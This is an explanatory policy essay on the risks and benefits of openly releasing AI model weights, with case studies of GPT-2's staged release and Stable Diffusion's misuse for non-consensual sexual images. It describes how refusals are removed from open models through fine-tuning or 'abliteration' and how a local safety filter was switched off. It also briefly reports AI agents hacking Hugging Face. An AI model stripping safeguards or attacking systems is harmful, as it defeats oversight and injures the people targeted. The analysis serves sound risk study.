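# Open release of powerful AI software: the risk of misuse and the cost of being unprepared

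## What open release is and why it might be dangerous

Open release is the publication of an AI model in a form that anyone can download, run and change. The practice comes from academic research and open-source software, where people publish their work so that others can check it and build on it. Openly released models can now write text and code, answer scientific questions and generate images. Of the 96 models that the analyst firm RedMonk (2026) tracks, 51% are open in some way. Some developers have switched between open and closed release. OpenAI eventually published GPT-2, its 2019 text generator, kept the successor GPT-3 closed, and returned to open release with gpt-oss in 2025. Meta published its Llama models but kept a newer model, Muse Spark, closed.

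The alternative to open release is a closed model, which people can use only through the developer's service. The developer can then monitor how people use the model and limit or stop that use. Critics fear that open release gives criminals, terrorists and hostile states a powerful tool that nobody can take back. Supporters answer that it also gives the tool to everyone who defends against such people, and that a few companies should not control such an important technology.

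### Weights and degrees of access

An AI model consists mainly of numbers, often many billions of them, called weights. The weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. To train a model, a developer runs it on examples, measures how far its outputs fall short, and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating the process many times. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts the training of Meta's Llama 2 models at 3.3 million hours of processor time, or about $6 million at rental prices at the time. Leading models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Someone who downloads the finished weights gets the model without paying to develop it.

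Access comes in degrees. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven:

| Level of access | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; only the developer uses the model (Google's Flamingo) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one website or app (Midjourney v7) |
| Access for other software | Send requests to the developer's servers from a program (Claude 4) |
| The same, with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the developer's terms (GPT-5) |
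| Open weights | Download the model and run it on any suitable computer (Llama 4, DeepSeek R1) |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Also study and rerun the training, within a licence (BLOOM) |
| Fully open | Use, change and share all of it without restriction |

The first four rows describe closed models. The last three describe open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. People often call such models "open source", but most don't meet that standard. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without its data and training code. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), the computer scientist James Landay urges developers to publish their training data and code as well.

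The weights matter most for misuse, because a person needs them to run and repurpose a model. Licences do little to prevent misuse. Meta's licence forbade military use of its models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

### Fine-tuning, safeguards and the missing undo button

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of new data. It costs far less than the original training but can change a model's behaviour considerably. Most fine-tuning is harmless or useful. For example, people fine-tune models to handle minority languages, draft legal documents or write up medical notes.

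Developers protect their models against misuse by training them to refuse harmful requests and by putting controls around them. They filter what users ask and what the model answers, use staff and software to look for suspicious patterns, and can close accounts. For instance, Anthropic automatically screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article.

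The outer controls disappear when someone runs the weights on their own machine, because no one else handles the requests. A little monitoring remains when people rent a specialised hosting service, because the host knows which models its customers use and can cooperate with the developer.

A model's trained refusals are part of its weights, so anyone who has the weights can remove them. One method is to fine-tune the model on examples in which it complies. Another, which hobbyists call "abliteration", is to find and delete the internal pattern associated with refusing. Thousands of models modified this way are available on Hugging Face, the main public library for open models, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Removing refusals once took time and deep expertise, but it became much more accessible in 2026, according to WBUR's *These AI models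 are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Users can also weaken refusals by accident when they fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose.

Some developers are now looking for safeguards that survive tampering. The most promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that this can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. A recent preprint mentioned by *Media Monitor* found no current method that withstands every tampering attack. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested the model by fine-tuning it for malicious tasks itself.

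Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, and Kapoor and colleagues note that customers can use it to undo refusals too. A developer who notices this can withdraw the service, which is not possible once the weights are published. Hugging Face can delete an open model, which will stop many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can still pass it on. This happened in March 2023 with Meta's first LLaMA model, which the company had intended only for approved researchers. The developer of a closed model can also replace a faulty version for every user at once, while people who run an open model may keep the old version for years, some of them because they want to use the fault.

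### The argument that open release is dangerous

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was an early academic treatment of the question. Bostrom dealt mainly with the publication of code and scientific ideas, and he judged its short-term effects mostly good. His worries concerned far more advanced AI. Openness might speed progress and so leave less time to prepare. It would also bring competitors closer together, so that no leader could pause for safety without losing the lead. And it would increase the number of independent groups that hold a powerful technology, which becomes a grave problem if attack costs less than defence. Bostrom imagined a microorganism that is inexpensive to engineer but prohibitively expensive to guard against. If each group able to make it independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of releasing it, the chance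 that none did would be 99% with ten groups and 37% with a thousand.

A year later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) examined dangers that could arise within about five years. It described AI as "dual-use", meaning that the same system can serve good and bad ends. For example, a program that finds flaws in software helps both the person who repairs them and the person who exploits them. AI also works cheaply and at scale, and it spreads fast. The report therefore argued that "absent the development of adequate defenses" progress would allow more people to carry out familiar attacks, more often and against more targets. One example was spear phishing, in which a swindler writes to a victim while posing as a friend or colleague. Researching each victim takes skilled labour, which limits how many people the swindler can approach, and automation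 removes that limit. The report proposed studying several arrangements, including risk assessment before publication, central services that let people use a capability without holding it, and sharing among trusted groups, but it did not call for an end to publication. It also warned against using security as a pretext for commercial secrecy.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, then asked when publication helps attackers more than defenders. Their answer supplies many of the tests below. In its present form the argument runs as follows:

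1. The model gives malicious people real uplift: they perform a harmful task better with it than without it.
2. Some of these people will obtain the model and be able to use it.
3. They can experiment with it in private and without limit.
4. They can remove its safeguards.
5. Defences against the resulting attacks come later than the model does.
6. Therefore open release leads to harm that restricted access would have prevented or postponed.

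The premises about uplift, capable users and late defences together imply that a model is dangerous, whoever hosts it. The premises about private experiment and removable safeguards are the reasons to think that an open model is more dangerous than a closed one. If those two premises fail because the safeguards of closed services are just as easy to get round, the model may still be dangerous, but not because it is open.

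Each premise can be tested. A controlled trial can refute the claim of uplift by showing that people with the model do no better at a task than people with a search engine and older tools. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 with roughly that result. Language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information for a biological attack. Information may also not be the main obstacle to such an attack. These results apply only to the models tested. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests could no longer rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

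The premise about obtaining and using the model fails if every dangerous person either already has an equivalent or lacks the skill to benefit from the release. Shevlane and Dafoe call the first possibility "counterfactual possession", meaning possession that would have happened without publication. An intelligence agency with its own AI researchers may gain little from a download, and so may a person who cannot install software. The people who gain most are in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, where they can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Published weights widen this zone to include people who could never have paid for training. Models that carry out long tasks by themselves widen it further because they require less skill from the user. Evidence that a capable state could have built the model anyway is therefore not enough to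 refute the premise, because most potential attackers are not capable states.

Being able to experiment privately with an open model would give a misuser little advantage if developers of closed models rarely caught anyone. This is a serious possibility for some kinds of misuse. A request to find the flaws in a piece of software looks much the same whether it comes from the software's owner or from a thief, and Kapoor and colleagues doubted that developers could reliably tell the two apart through monitoring. Users of open models are also limited by the computing they can pay for. Some open models run on a laptop or phone, but others need specialised hardware that the user must buy or rent.

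A published model would refute the premise about safeguards if it stayed harmless despite determined, well-funded attempts to change it, or if it had never learned the dangerous skill and could not be taught it cheaply. Evidence that a model refuses harmful requests in the form its developer published is irrelevant to the premise.

The premise that defences arrive late is the hardest to judge in general, because fields differ so much. When somebody discloses a flaw in a program, the maker can often write a repair within weeks and send it to users automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that this is why disclosure so often helps computer security, and that AI researchers borrowed the lesson too quickly. They contrast it with a 2003 disclosure in which a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Many misuses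 of AI exploit something even harder to replace. For example, criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They explicitly excluded all other benefits of openness from this comparison.

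### The case for openness

Those other benefits are large, and some of them concern security too. Elizabeth Seger, a technology policy researcher at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, was lead author of *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a widely known assessment of the risks. She nevertheless finds one argument for open models especially clear, which is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it will do for everyone who depends on it. Kapoor and colleagues see this as a kind of private authority over access to information, which open models disperse because others can set different rules. Bostrom, despite his worries, also expected openness to make it less likely that a small group would monopolise the benefits of AI. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*,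 published in the Journal of Democracy, defends open models as tools that activists can use against authoritarian governments.

Open release also makes models easier to scrutinize. Outside researchers can examine an open model's inner workings, test it for weaknesses and repeat one another's experiments years later. The makers of closed models regularly retire old versions, which makes it impossible to check old results. Advocates compare open models to Linux, the open-source operating system, whose flaws a large community finds and repairs. A community can find flaws in an open model in the same way, but its repairs are less effective because a correction does not reach the copies that people have already altered. Developers also cannot patch a model's skill at breaking into computers as they would a software flaw, so the repairs have to be made in all the other software that the model might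 attack.

Defenders also need capable models, but closed services sometimes block their requests because security filters cannot distinguish defenders from attackers. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, its questions triggered the security filters of closed models, so it used an open model instead.

Most organisations choose between open and closed models on the more everyday grounds of privacy and cost. A hospital or bank that runs a model on its own computers need not send confidential records to another company. Open models usually cost less, and poorer communities can adapt them to languages and purposes that no large company serves. Open models may also prevent a "monoculture", in which thousands of products depend on one company's model and all fail together. But they could also have the opposite effect, since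 Bostrom expected open development to encourage many groups to reuse the same design.

Kapoor and colleagues qualify several of these benefits. Much research needs the data a model was trained on, which the weights alone do not reveal. Open developers see less of how people use their models, so they have less to learn from. Competition among those who build on open models does not reduce the market power of the few companies that make the chips.

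Even people who accept the danger can object that restriction may not work, or may be too burdensome. Writers for the Knight First Amendment Institute agree that AI poses risks of misuse, but compare restricting it to enforcing limits on nuclear weapons, which has taken treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nuclear enforcement could target a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, but files that anyone can copy have no equivalent. Hedlin (2026) also observes, in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, that most of the capable open models now come from Chinese developers. An American ban would leave those models in place.

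Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to disregard the old argument that somebody else will publish anyway. They say each researcher should ask instead what the whole field ought to do, since otherwise everyone can excuse a harmful publication by pointing at everyone else. This is sound advice for a field that can agree on a norm, but it is less useful to a government that controls only some of the developers and must account for what the others will do.

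Commercial interests affect the whole dispute. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted an open letter by 35 companies that warned the US government against restricting open software too much. He argued that open models strengthen security, speed innovation and give countries sovereignty, as Tech Policy Press reported. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models. Anthropic, whose chief executive Dario Amodei urges more caution, sells access to closed models. Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides keeps the discussion shallow. Such self-interest is a reason to ask both companies for evidence, though hardly a reason to dismiss either position.

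There are also positions in between. Under staged release, a developer gives access in steps, first to chosen partners or in a weaker version, and publishes more widely as confidence grows. Thinking Machines Lab publishes its models' weights, but accepts in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that release is irreversible. It proposes to judge both whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it.

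### Marginal risk, and how small additions accumulate

Much of the disagreement about open release arises because people make different comparisons. It is true that an open model can describe a dangerous virus, and also true that an encyclopaedia can. Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed measuring marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models, tools and information. They set out a six-step procedure and applied it to the automatic discovery of software flaws.

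1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the attackers range from single hackers to groups with the backing of a state.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have long had tools that bombard a program with odd inputs until it breaks.
3. Establish the defences that exist without open models. Defenders run the same tools first, pay outsiders who report flaws, and arrange protection in layers so that one failure is not fatal.
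4. Look for evidence of added risk. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had succeeded in automating the search with an open model.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition. Language models had already improved defenders' search tools, and defenders have better access to their own systems.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep their access to the best tools and pay for their use, and that better models would not sharply change the balance.

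They judged the marginal risk low in this case, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, where they found the defences weak. So the fact that nobody can revoke an open model mattered greatly for these images but little in the first case. They also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left some step incomplete. Those six studies could not, by themselves, establish that open models had made matters worse, though this did not show that they were wrong.

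An estimate of this kind can go out of date. The low figure for software flaws rested on assumptions about models that did not yet exist, and in September 2026 Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major risk of cyberattack. Kapoor and colleagues had said that the risk would change as models and defences did. They also named three other limits of the procedure: it does not weigh risks against benefits, so it cannot be used to decide whether to publish a model; it covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of; and it can show that several parties need to act together but cannot make them do so.

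Bengio and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. If twenty successive releases each raise some risk by 5% over the level before it, the risk ends up about 2.7 times what it was at the start. Every developer can still truthfully report a small marginal risk, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Comparing a new model with those already available invites this kind of buildup. OpenAI published gpt-oss after concluding that it posed no substantially greater danger than existing models, a standard that Özcan and colleagues called a moving target.

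Small increases in risk can add up, so a series of reassuring comparisons between one release and the next cannot establish that the total risk is acceptable. Risk may not have accumulated, because defences may improve between releases and a second tool for the same crime adds less risk than the first. Judging the total also requires a comparison with a fixed point, such as the situation before the first release, that takes into account improvements in defence over the same period.

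### Why lack of foresight would enlarge the damage

Whether defences arrive in time depends on when people learn that they need them. The usual pattern of AI progress gives some warning. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes this pattern with a simple model. A developer invests i dollars, which buy an amount of computation b = f_h(i). That computation yields a model with performance p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)). Because f_h improves as chips become cheaper and f_a improves as methods become more efficient, the same investment yields a better model each year.

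Falling training costs have two effects. The access effect is that more and more people can afford a given level of performance. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that any fixed budget buys more, including the budgets of the richest developers, so the leaders stay ahead while others reach the leaders' earlier level. A few large companies will therefore usually develop dangerous abilities first, and others will have them later. Pilz and colleagues call this delay a critical period, in which governments can learn of the danger and prepare. The period ends immediately if a leading developer publishes its model's weights.

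The pattern has exceptions. Developers do not always notice what their models can do. Some biological design tools need little computation, so small laboratories may build them first. When performance nears a ceiling, followers catch up with the leaders. A better model may also not help with defence, since even a very capable protein-prediction system might not find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one.

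The policy researcher Helen Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes tracking the most advanced models from keeping a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, out of the wrong hands. The most advanced models always require enormous resources, which governments can watch, but a fixed ability gets cheaper every year until it runs on a home computer. She compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until inspectors had to worry about anyone with a large plot of soil. Permanent restriction would then be oppressive and useless. She recommends using the time before an ability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to strengthen society against it by helping operators of critical infrastructure, improving defensive software, checking orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective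 equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar view on the grounds that controlling AI's spread becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and obstructs good uses along with bad ones.

Three quantities make the idea more exact. Lead time, L, is the number of months between the first appearance of an ability in a closed model and the arrival of an open-weight model that matches it. Adaptation time, A, is the number of months that society needs to put adequate defences in place once it knows of the ability. The exposure period, E, is the time in which the ability is openly available and the defences are not ready:

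E = max(0, A − L)

If open models catch up with closed ones in 6 months and defences take 18, the exposure period is 12 months. If defences take only 4 months, there is no exposure period. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, which is enough time for quick repairs but little more.

The formula applies when people recognise the ability on the day it first appears. If they recognise it D months later, the exposure becomes E = max(0, A + D − L). With an adaptation time of 18 months and a lead of 6, a delay of 4 months lengthens the exposure from 12 months to 16. D is negative if people forecast the ability and begin work before it appears. If they begin 6 months ahead, the exposure falls to 6 months. Toner's buffer is the difference L − D, and she proposes two ways to lengthen it. Developers can delay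 open release, which raises L, and researchers can predict dangerous abilities earlier, which lowers D.

A month lost through lack of foresight is therefore as harmful as a month lost through slow work on the defences or early publication. The problem is easy to overlook because wasted months have no visible consequence as long as the buffer is longer than the adaptation time. Once the slack has gone, each further month of delay adds a month of exposure. People who did not expect the danger are also likely to have no plans for limiting an attack and recovering from it.

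The formula rests on assumptions that do not always hold. It counts exposure from the release of an open model, but people also misuse closed models, by tricking their filters or by asking for help that looks innocent. The danger can therefore begin before L has passed, and harm can occur even when the exposure is zero. Thieves might also steal a closed model's weights, which would shorten the lead without anyone noticing, although no theft had been publicly confirmed by December 2025. The formula also treats defences as either ready or not, but a large bank may repair its systems a year before a small hospital does. Finally, it assumes that an adequate defence exists. Where none does, A never ends, and extra lead time only postpones the harm.

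The quantities are also not wholly independent. An open model may shorten A if defenders use it to find and repair weaknesses, or if its publication alarms people who ignored earlier warnings. L can shrink after models are released, because, as Toner notes, someone may discover a technique that makes them much better at hacking. Finally, E measures only the length of exposure in months, so it is larger for a year of more convincing spam, which is a nuisance, than for a week of exposure to an engineered epidemic, which could be a catastrophe.

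### Questions for a particular release

The arguments for danger and for openness cannot settle whether a given release did harm. Five questions identify facts that someone could check to test each argument.

What warning did people have, and was it specific enough to act on? The answer gives a value to D and distinguishes a danger that nobody foresaw from one that people foresaw and neglected. Who could have acted on the warning? It may have been the developer, who can delay or alter a release, or it may have been a software company, a hosting platform, a laboratory supplier or a legislature. The people who had the warning may not have had the power to act on it. How long did it take, from first knowledge of the danger, to get a working defence to most of those who needed it? This is the adaptation time, and a published promise does not count as a defence when measuring it.

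Assessing the danger of open release requires knowing what harm has been documented and how much of it openness added. Police records and victim counts show that attacks have happened, whereas laboratory demonstrations show only that they are possible. Where victims keep silent or attackers leave no trace of the model they used, missing records are weak evidence of safety, but they are not evidence of harm. Working out how much harm openness added requires comparing what people did with an open model to what the same people could have done with a closed service, an older model, or no AI at all.

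## GPT-2 in 2019: a text generator held back for nine months

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a fairly obscure research laboratory, announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any English text. Its researchers had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 8 million web pages, which they gathered by following links that Reddit users had rated well. When they gave it two sentences about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced a news story about the discovery. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it did badly on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water.

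The full GPT-2 model had 1.5 billion weights. AI researchers usually published such models, but OpenAI released only a version with 124 million weights and withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. It feared people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. Over the next nine months it published the larger versions in stages, making GPT-2 the first language model released this way.

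| Month in 2019 | Version published | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report and a model contract for sharing with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

The delay was meant to give OpenAI time to study each version before publishing a larger one, and to let the public get used to the idea that a machine might have written what they were reading. OpenAI gave four research groups access to the larger versions. The University of Oregon studied bias, the University of Texas at Austin studied detection, and Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied propaganda.

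### What OpenAI and its partners learned

Invented news is of little use to a propagandist if readers don't believe it, so Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the organisation Politiwatch tested how credible people found GPT-2's writing. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) presents the findings. In an early experiment, a person picked out the better samples, as a propagandist might. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers judged these articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

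Picking samples by hand hides how often a program fails, so Kreps and McCain ran a second experiment with unselected stories. They took the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and OpenAI used it to generate 300 stories with each of the three larger versions. Software removed stray advertisements. For each version, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined these ratings into a score from 1 to 10, which averaged 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant. Many readers who noticed mistakes explained them away because the story seemed plausible. Some called a story "fake news", but none suspected that a program had written it.

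The experiment measured first impressions of a single story, which is far from showing that such text could change anyone's vote. OpenAI cited the narrow gap between the two largest versions as a reason to publish the full model, but it had released the smaller of the two only three months earlier. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the version from May, a significant difference. Comparing each release with the one just before it lets small additions to risk accumulate.

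Software recognised GPT-2's text better than readers did, though not well enough. OpenAI's simple detector, which used words and pairs of words, was right 88% of the time on the smallest version's most varied output and 74% on the full model's, compared with 50% for guessing. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, as somebody trying to evade detection might, accuracy was 76%. OpenAI's stronger November detector, a fine-tuned version of a separate language model called RoBERTa, was about 95% accurate on the full model's text, but less accurate on short passages.

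OpenAI estimated that a working detector would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%, because most messages online come from people. Suppose that machines write 10,000 of every million posts and that a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It catches 9,500 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 human ones, so people wrote about five in six of the posts it flags. At 99.9% accuracy, it catches 9,990 and wrongly flags 990. Solaiman and colleagues therefore expected websites to keep relying on other clues, such as how quickly an account writes and how many accounts share an internet address.

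Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. They collected manifestos by white-supremacist attackers, speeches by the leader of Islamic State, and Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writings, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each collection. They gave every copy the opening "The greatest danger facing the world today is", then used the last sentence of each answer to prompt the next. They extracted the most distinctive words from about 50 such texts per copy and sorted the texts by topic. The texts fell into clear ideological groups, though the copies sometimes strayed from their ideology. The white-supremacist copy, for example, called for the destruction of Christianity for several lines, apparently because one manifesto had set out its opponents' arguments to rebut them.

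Fine-tuning also made the texts much harder to detect. The researchers tested them with Grover, another text generator that can also identify machine-written news, and it missed most of them. But Grover almost never flagged human writing as machine-written, so an investigator would have grounds to suspect an account if it flagged even one or two in a hundred of that account's posts. The researchers showed that the adaptation worked, but they did not test whether the texts would persuade anyone or whether extremists who already had writers would gain much from a machine.

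Finally, OpenAI looked for actual misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns, and by consulting security experts. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, mostly after the publicity in February, and a handful of explicit plans. It found no malicious code or attacks, and the people who talked about misuse showed little technical understanding. The search was least able to detect the most capable potential attackers, since intelligence agencies do not plan their operations on public forums. OpenAI acknowledged this, and knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. When it published the full model in November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

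### Critics and copies

Many researchers disliked the decision from the start. In reactions collected by the technology site Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science, and Mark Riedl said that secrecy made the model look more impressive while preventing anyone from replicating it. In a message quoted by The Next Web, Matt Gardner complained that journalists had seen results from the large model in advance but no researcher he knew of had. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, replied that the company was partly trying to start a conversation about how to assess such risks and who should do it.

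Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, made a fuller case for publication in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Zhang argued that society has to restrict destructive technologies, such as chemical weapons, but that deceptive ones, such as photo editing, lose most of their power once everyone knows about them. Zhang also argued that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough to misuse directly, that science suffers when outsiders cannot verify a claim, and that if OpenAI wanted a delay, it should at least commit to a release date. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, countered that fake media was easier to make than ever and that people relied more than ever on social media for the truth. Public awareness also protects better against forgery than against sheer volume. The Middlebury researchers pointed out that extremists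 often try to overwhelm a conversation, which they can do even if nobody believes them.

The complaint about outside checks had merit. OpenAI's answer was its partnerships, but it chose the partners, and their contract required its written approval to publish, which it could refuse on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that testers would not fear losing it after an unflattering result. In *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers (2019) proposed that reviewers study the code of a smaller model and vote on whether to publish the large one.

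Critics also doubted that secrecy could last. A day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) estimated that a copy would cost about $100,000 and take at least a couple of months. Howard welcomed the extra time, but a foreign power planning to disrupt an election could easily afford the price, while many of the people who would have to defend against it could not. OpenAI had conceded in its announcement that others could rebuild the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first.

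Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced a copy of GPT-2 in June. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes about 200 hours of work and €600 to €800 of Leahy's own money, with most of the computing donated by Google. Leahy planned to publish the copy on 1 July unless somebody offered a convincing reason not to, but decided against it after discussions with other researchers. By then OpenAI had helped evaluate the copy and found it poor. *Addendum* reports that it scored 109.47 on a standard test of word prediction, against 8.63 for GPT-2 (lower is better). Leahy had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI but got some training details wrong.

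Two master's students at Brown University succeeded in August. They had never worked on language models before, according to *OpenGPT-2* (2019) by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues. They adapted Grover's published code, and Google again donated the computing, worth about $50,000. Their model closely matched GPT-2 on most tests. They put its weights online, arguing that such models were the best tool for recognising machine-written text. They also rebuilt the training data that OpenAI had withheld. In 2023 people were still downloading the dataset nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

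OpenAI's lead over open models therefore lasted six months, although its staged release took nine. By August, OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In *Import AI 375*, a retrospective on the episode, Clark (2024) suspected that the secrecy had inspired some of the copies, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. The detectors were still inadequate in November, so adaptation took longer than the lead and there was an exposure period. No harm from it was recorded, which suggests that a long exposure to a weak capability may do very little harm.

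### False alarm or cheap rehearsal

GPT-2 was weak by later standards. It could continue a text but often lost track of the subject, and a person had to sift through its output. Today's free models follow instructions, keep up long conversations and write working software. GPT-2 also became so cheap to reproduce that no developer could have kept its ability scarce for long. Clark estimated that training it cost at most $100,000 in 2019 and at most $500 five years later, and Willison (2024) described a program that trains the smallest version in 90 minutes for $20.

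Clark, who had helped write the original announcement, concluded that all the misuses OpenAI predicted had happened by 2024, but mostly with much better models, later than expected and with milder effects so far. The most disruptive use, mass-producing low-grade web pages to earn money, was not on OpenAI's list. Clark also noticed that misuse grew when simple interfaces such as ChatGPT appeared. Because ChatGPT is a closed service, this suggests that ease of use mattered more than access to the weights for spam and propaganda.

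One interpretation is that OpenAI raised a false alarm about a harmless program, withheld it from honest researchers for months and damaged its own credibility. Another is that the delay let OpenAI practise on a weak model, when mistakes would do little harm. It drafted a contract for sharing models, learned how far detectors fell short, and found that laboratories had no reliable way to tell one another what they were about to publish.

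The record of misuse does not show which of these readings is right, because both assume that GPT-2 itself did little damage. They disagree about whether the practice made later releases safer, which a count of attacks in 2019 does not measure. The count is also unreliable, because OpenAI could not observe the skilled attackers it worried about most. There is some evidence against a third reading, that the delay prevented serious harm. A full-size copy was public from August and the original from November, and no wave of attacks followed either release. But nobody can know what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model in February, before anyone had heard the warning.

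Developers continued to use staged release after GPT-2. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that some experts still recommended it, and in 2026 Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks and Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. This continued use is only weak evidence that staged release works.

Warnings that do not come true are hard to learn from. People who thought the alarm over GPT-2 was absurd may dismiss the next one, even if the next model is far more capable, while those who raised the alarm may believe their caution prevented misuse. Clark advised supporting strong claims with strong evidence. OpenAI had warned of impersonation without running an experiment on it. A warning is easier to judge later if it names the ability that would make misuse practical. Solaiman and colleagues came close to doing this in November 2019, when they wrote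 that GPT-2 still could not consistently produce convincing messages without human supervision. Anyone could test a later model for that ability, whatever they thought of the alarm over GPT-2.

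## Stable Diffusion since 2022: sexual images made with a free image generator

Stable Diffusion is an AI model that makes pictures from written descriptions. The London company Stability AI published its weights in August 2022 for anyone to download for free. People misused the model almost at once, whereas OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 took years to come true. Fortune (2023) reported that some users quickly learned to make pornography with Stable Diffusion, often showing celebrities who had not consented. By spring 2023, people were also using image generators to depict child sexual abuse.

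### How Stable Diffusion differed from closed generators

Developers train a model of this kind by adding random speckles, known as noise, to captioned pictures until nothing recognisable remains, and teaching the model to reverse the process. The finished model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's description. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on samples from LAION, a list of about 6 billion captioned pictures on the web that European researchers had compiled. Such a model can combine things that appeared separately in its training data, so if the data included both children and adult nudity, it can produce sexual pictures of children unless something prevents it.

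OpenAI had announced DALL-E 2, a closed image generator, in April 2022, so its lead over open models was less than five months. The Internet Watch Foundation is a British non-profit that finds child abuse images and has them removed from the internet. Its *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) describes how the developers of DALL-E and Midjourney, another closed generator, limit misuse by keeping sexual pictures out of the training data and rejecting requests that contain forbidden words. The foundation judged that both measures worked well.

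Stability AI's licence also forbade the exploitation of children, and the company released the model with a filter for explicit pictures. But the filter ran on the user's computer, where the user could switch it off. The model took up only a couple of gigabytes and worked without an internet connection.

### Files that imitate real people

Users fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to depict particular people. A technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, greatly reduced the computing power this required by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. People can share the additional weights as a small file, separately from the model. Many of these files make the model imitate a style of drawing, while others make it depict a particular person. Making a file of a person takes only a few dozen photographs and a good home computer, so anyone who posts pictures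 on social media can become a target.

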